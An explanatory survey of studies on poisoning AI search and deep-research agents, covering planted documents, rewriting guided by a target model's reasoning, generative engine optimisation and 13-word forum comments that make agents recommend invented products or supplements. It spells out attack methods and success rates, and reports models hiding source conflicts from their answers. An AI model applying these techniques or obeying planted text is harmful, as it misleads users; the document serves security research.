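
CorruptRAG's success rates in these tests were 28% to 77%, much lower than in its original tests. The two sets of tests used different models, document collections and scoring, so a success rate from one paper is weak evidence of how well the same attack would work elsewhere.

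### Models that reason before answering

Newer models often write out a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, which might be expected to help them catch a lone false document. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the chain of thought to attack three such models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

The planted document imitates the target model's reasoning. It introduces the problem, presents some evidence and reaches the attacker's answer. A second model, acting as the attacker, reads the target's answer, its reasoning and the list of retrieved documents, works out why the planted document failed, and rewrites it up to three times. If the search missed the document, the rewrite makes it more relevant. If the target read the document but rejected it, the rewrite counters the evidence that the target preferred.

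Song and colleagues report exposure and uptake separately. The table gives their results in percent for 100 of the Natural Questions, with one planted document and five retrieved passages.

| Model | Success of first draft | Exposure after rewriting | Uptake after rewriting | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 99 | 66.7 | 66 |
| Qwen3 | 34 | 95 | 77.9 | 74 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21 | 97 | 53.6 | 52 |

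On the other two collections, the final success rate was between 59% and 80%. Most of this success came from the rewriting. Across all the tests, the first draft of a single planted document succeeded only 21% to 47% of the time.

For comparison with older attacks, the researchers used two smaller Qwen models, one ordinary and one trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1. A single PoisonedRAG text, which makes a false claim, succeeded 58% of the time on the ordinary model and 51% on the reasoning model. A text instructing the model to ignore its other sources succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning model. Reasoning therefore helped much more against the crude instruction than against the false claim.

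AdversarialCoT reached 72% and 74% on the same two models, but only after revisions based on feedback that the older attacks did not receive. Its first drafts scored 53% and 56%, close to PoisonedRAG's scores. A fair test would allow revisions for every attack.

The need for feedback also limits who could use this method. The attacker has to test the document on the target system several times and read its reasoning, which many commercial systems do not show in full. Practising on a different model works less well. When the researchers refined documents on one model and used them against another, the success rate fell in 15 of 18 combinations, by as much as 65%.

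### Tilting an opinion

All of these experiments use short factual questions. An attacker who wants to sway opinion on a topic, such as whether people should become vegetarian, has to bias many answers about it in the same direction.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 80 controversial topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against. GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions about each topic. The researchers then chose a side and took the five documents supporting it that were least relevant to the questions, and so least likely to reach the model.

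A language model made small edits to the documents, working in points raised in the questions while keeping most of the original wording. A program then added a string of about ten tokens to make each document rank higher. Neither change added false claims or altered which side the documents took. The attack therefore works mainly by moving genuine arguments for one side ahead of those for the other. In one test, the share of the top three passages that supported the attacker's side rose from 43% to 70%.

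A separate model scored each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and the researchers averaged the size of the change in score after the attack. Answers to controversial questions vary even without an attack, by about 0.24 on average. With the attack, the average change was about 0.49 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. An adapted version of PoisonedRAG produced an average change of 0.33 to 0.38.

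The attack therefore added about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to one answer in four moving by one step, for example from neutral to supportive. The effect is much smaller than the 90% success rates for factual questions, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The 0-to-2 scale also ignores direction, so it counts answers that moved away from the attacker's side. In a separate test, editing the five most relevant documents instead of the five least relevant raised the figure for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.64 to 0.72, and a real attacker could also choose to edit the most relevant ones.

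Gong and colleagues also tested whether the slanted answers influenced readers. They gave 27 college students a clean system and another 27 a poisoned one. The students used their group's system for three rounds on each of two topics, then rated their own views from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The attack favoured becoming vegetarian, and the average rating was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the poisoned group. It opposed colonising space, where the averages were 0.76 and 0.59. Both differences are fairly large and in the attacker's direction. But the groups were small and the students gave their ratings after using the system, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

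### Agents that have to find the planted page

Most of these tests place the attacker's text in a collection that the system searches once for passages similar to the question. Zou and colleagues justify assuming that an attacker can add text to the collection by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Such edits may get text into a collection, but an agent that runs many searches of its own may still never retrieve it.

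*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the business software company Salesforce, measured how much this matters. It used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires several linked searches to identify something from a list of clues. The wrong answers were mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models had made on these questions, so they were at least plausible. The agents ran on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

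In one version of the test, the researchers forced a planted document into the agents' search results. The agents then gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. Accuracy fell from more than 20% to nearly zero. The agents also ran fewer searches and reported more confidence in their answers. According to Salesforce, they stopped looking for information and tried to confirm the document's claims instead, and they often gave its answer even when they found no support for it.

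In a more realistic version, the agent had to find the documents itself among more than 100,000 clean ones. With one planted document per question, written to fit all the clues, the larger agent gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the agent believed about 80% of the planted documents it found, as in the forced version, it found one for only about 29% of the questions, so failing to find them protected it far more than its own judgement did.

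The attack still worked when the planted documents were less closely matched to the question. To imitate an attacker who knows the subject but not the exact question, the researchers broke each question into three facts and planted a document about each. The larger agent gave the attacker's answer 18.5% of the time. Of these experiments, this one is probably the most similar to publishing pages on the open web, although its search tool ranked documents only by the words they shared with the query, unlike a commercial search engine.

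BrowseComp is also unusually hard. The larger agent got fewer than a quarter of the questions right without any attack. The attack added more of the attacker's chosen wrong answers than it removed correct answers, so many of its successes replaced one wrong answer with another. On an easier question, a planted page would probably have to compete with more honest pages that agree with each other.

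The newest models attacked in these experiments (the gpt-oss models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5) all date from 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Once a refined document reached the three reasoning models, they followed it 54% to 83% of the time, and the gpt-oss agents followed about 80% of the documents forced on them. More capable models did only slightly better in the Salesforce test. When the planted document arrived in the fourth or fifth search, after the agent had gathered other evidence, gpt-oss-120B sometimes still found the right answer, though much less often than without an attack.

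## Why does a model accept one source over another?

When a model repeats a planted claim, it has usually accepted that claim over conflicting information from other pages in the input, its training, or both. Such conflicts are common even without an attacker. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 25% of unambiguous questions returned contradictory evidence.

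How a model should handle a conflict between sources depends on the cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results for 458 questions and had experts label why the results disagreed. If some pages are out of date, the model should use the newest figures. If the sources express different opinions, it should present each side, and if a page is wrong, it should ignore it. The models the researchers tested often failed to respond appropriately, but did much better when told to first identify the type of conflict.

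An attacker can make misinformation look like a conflict between old and new information. CorruptRAG's planted texts describe the right answer as outdated and present the wrong one as a newer finding. Preferring the newer source is sensible when the facts have changed, but here it can lead a model to accept the wrong answer. Cattan and colleagues' collection is little help in measuring how often this happens, because experts found misinformation in the results for only five questions.

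### One page against the model's training

A model that reads only one page on a subject nearly always accepts what the page says. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the page's answer at least 94% of the time when it contradicted their training. Their certainty about their original answer made little difference. By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as relying on memory for well-known facts and deferring to retrieved text when unsure. The first paper's experiments did not prompt models to recall what they already knew, which may explain part of the disagreement.

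A plausible document can still lead current models to a wrong answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that the models reliably answered correctly on their own. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting the most believable wrong answer. After reading an encyclopaedia-style version of the document, the five models switched to the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer most often.

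The models accepted false information much less often on FaithEval, an older test whose false documents contradict common sense. *MillStone* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of 533,000 claims, where plausible falsehoods caused more confusion than blatant errors. A false closing time for a library should therefore be easier to plant than an absurd claim about it. However, none of these tests included an accurate page that contradicted the false information.

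### Who is making the claim

A web search usually returns several pages, and the model can see where each one comes from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how much the source affects the model's answer. They started with 373 invented people, places, products and other entities, so that no model could know the facts from training. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting descriptions.

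Each model read the two descriptions as tables and chose between the conflicting details in a multiple-choice question. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option, first without naming any sources and then with a source attached to each table. The sources were also invented, and comprised government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The source preference is the change that the labels cause:

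$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with labels}) - P(A \mid \text{without labels})$$

Suppose one table gives a woman's birth year as 1961 and the other as 1968. Without source labels, the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.55. When labels attribute 1961 to a civil registry and 1968 to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.75. The preference for the registry is the difference, 20 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results so that a model's tendency to favour one position would not distort them.

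One study tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 favoured information with a named source over information without one. Across the models, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

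Although this ranking would favour a regulator's page over an anonymous comment, every agency in the experiment was fictional, so an official-sounding name was enough to move the answer. An attacker who runs a website can choose such a name. Someone commenting on a forum has less freedom because the site's address shows where the text came from, but the comment can still claim to quote an official body.

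Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked directly about 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in the experiment but was stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way.

Most models also choose an answer when they have no basis for choosing one. In a test without source labels, nothing in the tables could settle the question, and the models had the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20% or less, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half.

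### Repetition and agreement

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn the models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and from a larger number of social media users. They presented this difference in numbers in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences changed.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
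|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

The models' apparent preference for the majority was mostly a response to seeing the same text twice. All 13 favoured social media over the government when the social media claim appeared in two tables, even when both tables came from one user. They still favoured the government when a single table named two users. If they had been counting independent sources, a single table naming two users should have had about as much effect as two separate tables, and a user repeating the same table should have had no effect.

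A 30-point shift would turn a model's 15-point preference for a regulator's figure into a 15-point preference for a forum user's figure. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Several websites often carry the same text for innocent reasons, such as a shared press release, but somebody may also have paid for the copies. Either way, one claim can reach the model several times. The experiment used exact copies, so it did not test whether a claim reworded on five websites gains as much as one copied word for word. A search engine might also remove exact duplicates before they reach the model.

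Schuster and colleagues tried to train the bias out of Gemma-3-4B, a small model. They kept the original as a fixed "teacher", *t*, and trained a copy, the "student", *s*, to match its probabilities by minimising

$$L = 0.2\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big).$$

*U* is an input without repetition, *R* is the same input with one table repeated, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer changes when a table appears twice.

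The student was trained on newspapers and individuals, then tested on government agencies and social media users with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a government source competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

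The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked just as well in these experiments. Their method would be more useful on the web, where copies are harder to spot, but they have not tested it there. The experiments also used short tables in English and did not let the models reason before answering. All 13 models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The results are better evidence that repetition can outweigh credibility than of how often it does so in a commercial system.

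### How the page is written

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested how a passage's text, rather than its named source, affects which side a model takes. The researchers gave models a contentious yes-or-no question with two web passages, one for each side. They tested both orders and measured each passage's win rate, the share of contests in which the answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered most, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. The models were again poor at explaining their choices, with little correlation between the passages they called convincing when asked and the ones that won.

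Research on GEO examines the same question from the publisher's side. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term and a test collection, GEO-Bench, in 2024. According to *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Aggarwal's team found that light rewriting, such as adding statistics, quotations and citations, could substantially increase a page's presence in the answer. Later researchers have found the gains less dependable. Yuan and colleagues tried nine standard rewriting strategies on GEO-Bench and found that for nearly half of the items, none of them worked.

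Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, compared many of these methods under the same conditions. Each question came with five documents, and the researchers rewrote one of them. They measured its visibility with a position-adjusted word count:

$$\text{PAWC}(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_j(s_i)\,|s_i|\,w_i}{|\text{cites}(s_i)|},\qquad w_i=e^{-i/(N-1)}$$

For each of the *N* sentences in the answer, the formula divides the number of words, $|s_i|$, among the citations in that sentence. The number of those citations that go to document *j* is $c_j(s_i)$, and the weight $w_i$ makes earlier sentences count for more. Before weighting, a 20-word sentence that cites two documents once each gives each document 10 words. The table shows some of the results for two models that wrote the answers.

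| Rewriting method | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Uncommon words | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Technical terms | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Added quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Added statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Shorter text | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| AutoGEO | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| AgenticGEO | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| Sourirajan and colleagues' method | 32.6 | 29.6 |

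An unedited document scored about 20, equal to an even share among five documents. Single style changes added at most three or four points, and some that helped with one model had no effect or did slight harm with the other. The last three methods did better because they tailor the rewriting. AutoGEO learns rules from what a system tends to cite, AgenticGEO picks strategies to suit each page, and Sourirajan and colleagues' method also takes the competing pages into account.

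These gains shrink as other publishers adopt the same techniques. When all four competing documents had also been rewritten, a document rewritten with any single strategy scored lower than an unedited document did when none had been rewritten. Sourirajan and colleagues' own method lost 11.4% of its score.

The edits that increased visibility also made documents less faithful to the original page. Unedited documents scored 8.3 for faithfulness, those with added quotations 5.1, and those rewritten with the researchers' own method 4.9. The measure penalises true additions as well as false ones, so the drop does not show how much was made up. The instructions also forbade invented quotations and sources, a rule an attacker would have no reason to follow.

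### Whether rewritten pages still reach the model

Sourirajan and colleagues gave the rewritten document directly to the model, as most GEO studies do. Kim and colleagues made theirs compete in a full search first. They picked pages that had already reached the last stage of their system, rewrote them with ten methods, and ran the same searches again. The table gives the percentage of pages that passed each stage. The middle three rows are averages over the ten methods.

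| Rewritten part | In top 20 of search | In top 10 after reranking | Cited in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 50 |
| Body text | 53 | 84 | 47 |
| Title, headings and other structure | 71 | 83 | 52 |
| Both | 67 | 75 | 48 |
| Both, tailored to each stage | 75 | 80 | 58 |

AutoGEO raised a document's visibility by about a third with gpt-oss-120b when the document was certain to reach the model. But in Kim and colleagues' full search, rewriting body text with AutoGEO cut the share of pages cited from 50% to 39%. The longer text diluted the words that matched the question. Other methods replaced ordinary words with terms people don't search for, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating".

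Part of this damage comes from the design of the test. It used only pages already in the top ten, so at that stage a rewrite could harm but not help. The search tool also matched exact words, and with it AutoGEO lowered the share of pages in the top 20 from 58% to 37%. With a tool that compared meanings instead, the share fell only from 68% to 66%.

Changes to titles, headings and page descriptions helped most with the search, but the model took its citations mainly from the body text. The tailored method in the last row therefore changed both, putting key names and figures in the headings and descriptions and moving the main claim to the start of the body. A website's owner can do all of this, but someone who comments on another person's page cannot change its headings and has to rely on the page's existing rank.

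There is no common standard yet for comparing GEO methods. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that one method may rewrite a whole page while another may add only a short string of text, so a higher score may reflect more freedom to edit instead of a better technique. They propose recording which part of a page each method changes, how, and what quality the change is meant to convey, such as authority or relevance. They also want tests to report whether the answer still serves the user, which a visibility score does not measure. The paper contains no experiments.

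### Does the answer mention the disagreement?

A user could still catch a planted claim if the answer included a warning that the sources conflict, but often it doesn't. In Luo, Rath and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of responses noted that the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5.4 gave this warning most often. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings.

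In Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so users would not learn of the conflict. Claude flagged conflicts more often in its answers than in its reasoning. In all five models, answers that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to be right, though some were still false.

Models also differed in how they handled realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Both responses would be safer than passing on the claim, but correcting it is more useful to someone who still needs the leaflet.

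A model may fail to report disagreements between sources even when told to. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small Qwen model pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as two dates for Ireland's independence, and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It described the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 cases.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern in its internal activity that showed which document it was about to use. Strengthening that pattern raised the share of answers based on the second document from about 52% to 75%, and reversing it lowered the share to 32%. A separate pattern, in a later layer, was linked to whether the model mentioned the conflict between the documents. Adjusting that pattern and a related one made the model acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had not mentioned it before.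 In this model, at least, choosing a source and mentioning the conflict are partly separate processes, so training a model to pick better sources might not make it more likely to mention disagreements between them. Commercial models are much larger and may work differently.

Longer answers also include claims on which the sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B to write three-paragraph reports from web pages that contradicted each other. They split each report into individual claims and checked every claim against every page. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered this share only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen.

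That measure probably makes the reports look more one-sided than they were. If a report states that one page recommends a treatment and another advises against it, the software may count two contested claims, even though the reader has seen both sides. The researchers suspect this is why the detailed instructions seemed to help so little.

Agents that can search for more evidence do not reliably use that ability to settle conflicts between sources. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same and added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. The agents often failed to gather the records, compare them and act on what they showed. The false document was easier to use because it gave a direct answer, while the correct answer had to be pieced together from logs and spreadsheets.

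## Can one comment sway a deep-research report?

In most of these experiments, the planted documents are whole pages. Someone who comments on a forum thread controls far less of the page, but the thread already has a place in the search results, while a new page has to build its own ranking. In a 2026 study of deep-research agents, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how much this advantage helps an attacker. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

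### The same threads keep coming back

The attack works only if agents keep returning to the same pages. To test this, the Cornell researchers collected questions from people seeking advice, such as where to have brunch in Detroit, how to cancel Xfinity internet or which cryptocurrency to buy. GPT-5.1 reworded each question ten times, in forms ranging from a bare search phrase to a full sentence. The researchers then ran 176 questions, in 11 topic groups, through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three agents used Google results, and GPT-4o-mini wrote their reports.

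User-generated content (UGC) made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. Some UGC pages were recurring, meaning that an agent retrieved them for at least two questions in the same group. STORM had 163 recurring UGC pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. STORM retrieved its most frequent one for 16 questions. Some pages recurred for more than one agent. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37, so a comment on one of those pages could reach users of both.

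The number of recurring pages varied by topic. STORM had 48 for cancelling Xfinity, which people discuss at length on forums, but only one for weight-loss supplements.

Chen and Koudas found much less repetition in ChatGPT's sources, even between two runs of the same question. The findings are compatible, because an attacker needs only one page that appears often, even if most of the others change. The Cornell questions were also closely related, since each group was based on one to three original questions, so the test is weaker evidence about people who approach a topic differently.

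The researchers could see only the pages that commercial agents cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, and the agent cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 questions. For OpenAI Deep Research, the share was 0.4%, or three of 748 citations. It mostly cited established media, government sites and official product pages, but it may also have read forum threads that it did not cite.

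### A comment that nobody posted

The researchers thought it unethical to publish false recommendations, so they simulated the comments with GeoStorm, a program that sits between an agent and its search tool. The agent searches the live web as usual. If the results include a page the attacker has targeted, GeoStorm adds the planted text to the end of the content returned for that page. Otherwise it leaves the results unchanged, so the attacker cannot force a page into them.

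For each topic, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph promoting an invented product, restaurant or service. It then rewrote the paragraph to suit 80% of the questions in the group and cut it to about 13 words. The study presents WARP as an attack that doesn't require knowing how users will phrase their questions, but the simulated attacker had seen most of the questions.

In the main test, the agents read only search snippets, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests that all three agents make. The planted text lengthened a typical snippet by about 50%.

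Each agent then handles the snippet differently. In Co-STORM's simulated conversation between experts, a snippet enters the notes only if an expert cites it. STORM asks repeated rounds of questions and can retrieve the same thread several times before the model writes the report. OmniThink keeps only a few snippets for each section, so a planted one has to be chosen over snippets from other pages.

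### What thirteen words did

The table gives the results, in percent, for an attack on one page. A mention means that the report names the invented item.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

In each row, the first two rates multiply to give the third, apart from rounding.

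The invented items blended in well with the real ones. One Co-STORM report called a non-existent dating app the top choice for divorced men over 50, then listed real apps. Another discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum, then named an invented cryptocurrency, BananaCoin, as an emerging option.

The study's abstract makes the attack sound more successful than it was. It describes the attacker's content as "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports", but in the results tables that range is the rate of mentions only among reports where exposure occurred. Across all the reports counted, 21.7% to 37.1% mentioned the invented item and 34.4% to 60.6% cited the altered page.

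*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review from Peking University, repeats the abstract's version of the figure. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* correctly limits the figure to cases where the agent retrieved the page. Triedman put the success rate at 20% to 40% in a July 2026 podcast from Indicator, which fits the overall rates.

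Citations are a poor measure of whether the attack succeeded. Whenever Co-STORM retrieved the altered page, it cited it, but it named the invented item only about half the time. In the other cases, it may have cited the page for its genuine text.

Even the overall rates seem to leave out some questions. The researchers calculated them over "assigned" runs, which probably means runs for which they had found a recurring page to alter. Co-STORM's per-topic percentages are consistent with 39 mentions in 77 exposed runs, out of about 127 runs in total. If the other 49 or so of the 176 questions had no page to attack, the rate across all of them would be about 22% instead of 30.7%.

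The paper is also unclear about how many pages the attack altered in each topic group. It first describes altering the page that came up most often across the group, but later describes choosing the most frequent recurring page for each question. The second method could alter several pages per group, and it fits the results better. STORM's percentages for the Xfinity group imply 23 exposed runs, but no single page came up for more than 16 questions in its normal runs. One comment in one thread might therefore reach fewer questions than the table suggests.

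Altering more pages usually made the attack more effective. With up to three altered pages per question, the overall mention rate rose to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Altering every retrieved page from one forum community raised STORM's rate further, to 51.4%, but lowered OmniThink's to 20.0%. OmniThink retrieved altered text in 86.4% of those runs, so most of the failures happened after retrieval.

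### Longer comments and whole threads

The researchers also varied the length of the planted text for the Xfinity questions. With about 8 words, exposed reports usually cited the altered page, but most did not name the invented service. It appeared in 15% of exposed reports from Co-STORM, 25% from OmniThink and 43% from STORM. With about 21 words, enough for a full sentence, the rates were 100%, 50% and 89%, respectively. Longer text did not consistently raise them further.

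These percentages come from small numbers of reports. OmniThink's are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests only eight exposed runs at each length. A single report could therefore move the rate by 12.5 points. The results also varied between tests. With about 13 words, Co-STORM named the service in 72% of exposed reports in this test but in 41% for the same topic in the main test.

An agent with its own way of fetching pages might read a whole thread. To simulate this, the researchers took complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. Each agent then cut the text down in its usual way. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of the snippet test that also allowed three pages.

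| Agent | Planted share of retrieved text | Mention given exposure, full threads | Mention given exposure, snippets | Mention overall, full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.6 | 52.5 | 61.9 | 18.8 |
| STORM | 0.5 | 40.6 | 52.4 | 30.7 |
| OmniThink | 3.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |

Reading full threads instead of snippets made the agents less likely to repeat the planted name, but only by 9 to 12 percentage points. The planted text was ten times longer than in the snippet test, which probably offset some of the dilution by the rest of the thread. It was also at the end of the thread, which an agent may drop when shortening it. A real comment could appear higher up.

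The abstract also misdescribes this test. It gives 30% to 53% as the citation rate for an attack on a whole Reddit community, but the results table describes an attack on up to three pages, and the matching figures are again mention rates given exposure.

### Restaurants, cryptocurrency and supplements

The attack worked much better for some topics than others. The table gives the percentage of exposed reports that named the invented item in the one-page snippet test.

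| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 40.0 |
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5 | 27.3 | 50.0 |
| Cancelling Xfinity | 41.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3 | 18.2 | no exposure |

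The researchers suggest that models are more likely to recommend an unfamiliar name when it fits the topic naturally. Most cities have restaurants that a model has never encountered, so another one doesn't stand out, while an unknown cryptocurrency in a report on investments may raise doubts. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed report on cryptocurrency but usually left out the invented coin. The rates for vacuum cleaners may be low simply because the question asks which of two named products is better, so a third would be out of place.

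General questions about supplements were hard to attack because the agents rarely returned to the same forum pages. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on 460 questions about more obscure substances, such as experimental peptides and drugs that people take hoping to live longer. A model turned Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something into one question each, keeping any details they had given about doses, illnesses and other medicines. The planted text was written as if by a user who had been disappointed by the substance and had done better on an invented one.

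The planted text reached the agent for 21.5% of these questions, and the invented substance appeared in 10% of reports. In one example, Co-STORM summarised genuine user ratings of a drug, then added that some dissatisfied users had switched to the invented substance. These rates are lower than in the main test, but recommending an invented substance could do more harm than recommending an invented brunch spot. The setting is realistic. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community that discusses such substances, were banning new posts about peptides because companies were using them to try to influence AI answers.

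### What the simulation leaves out

GeoStorm placed the planted words in the snippet every time the agent retrieved a target page. A real search engine might take its snippet from another part of the thread, so the snippet test probably overstates how often an agent would see the planted words. The test with full threads avoids this problem, so its overall rates of 18% to 31% may better indicate what a comment could do.

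The simulated comments also faced no moderators. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had been removing manipulated content and inauthentic accounts for 20 years. Zhang told the same outlet that moderators would struggle to tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one. A comment only has to stay up until a search engine or an agent copies it, but the study did not measure how long that takes.

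All the promoted products were fictional. With a real product, other pages might support a planted recommendation or contradict it with bad reviews. The researchers also chose topics on which people want personal experience and forums rank well. They expect user-generated content to matter less for factual questions with authoritative sources.

The choice of model limits the results too. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The researchers did not test the attack on OpenAI's or Gemini's agent, because GeoStorm cannot intercept searches that run on the companies' own servers. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on search agents and similar systems, published up to September 2026, and found none that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product.

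However, Triedman told Indicator that a run costs about two cents, so an attacker could try many wordings on an open-source agent before posting anything.

### Do stronger models resist?

Later experiments use newer models but plant different kinds of text. The closest to a forum comment is in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani, 2026), where the attacker changes one sentence of an ordinary article to mention an invented brand. The sentence does not praise the brand or tell the reader to buy it. The test covered 1,000 articles, 60 brands and five models, including GPT-5-mini, and the questions never named the brand.

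In the most favourable conditions, 62.7% of all answers named the brand. The share was 75.9% among answers for which the system had retrieved the altered passage. A passing mention can be enough, even without a recommendation. But the test used a simple RAG system that searched a fixed collection containing the altered article, and some of the questions were written to match the article's original version. A real search would include many more competing pages, and a deep-research agent would have more chances to drop the brand.

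In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep-research agents with stronger models, but planted whole documents. They ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, they prepared a false conclusion and documents that supported it. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it just mentioned it.

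No report endorsed the false conclusions when the agents saw none of these documents. With one document in the search results, an average of 54.7% of reports did. Three documents raised the average only to 61.0%, and a fourth and fifth did not raise it further. More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three models on a general measure of ability but was misled most often when running WebThinker.

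Timing mattered more than the number of documents. Agents endorsed the false material in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw it just before writing the report. Further research gives an agent a chance to find contrary evidence, so a comment found in an early search may do less damage than one found at the end.

These documents were more persuasive than a typical forum comment. The standard versions looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the claims as social media posts, the average rate fell from 61.0% to 37.5%.

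They also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent. They could not add documents to its search results, so they supplied them as local files and left its web search on. Gemini endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was 8% with three documents from low-authority institutions and 28% with three social media posts. Gemini therefore did not treat all sources alike, although Zhang had told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. A comment from an unknown user might persuade Gemini less often than either of those figures suggests, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

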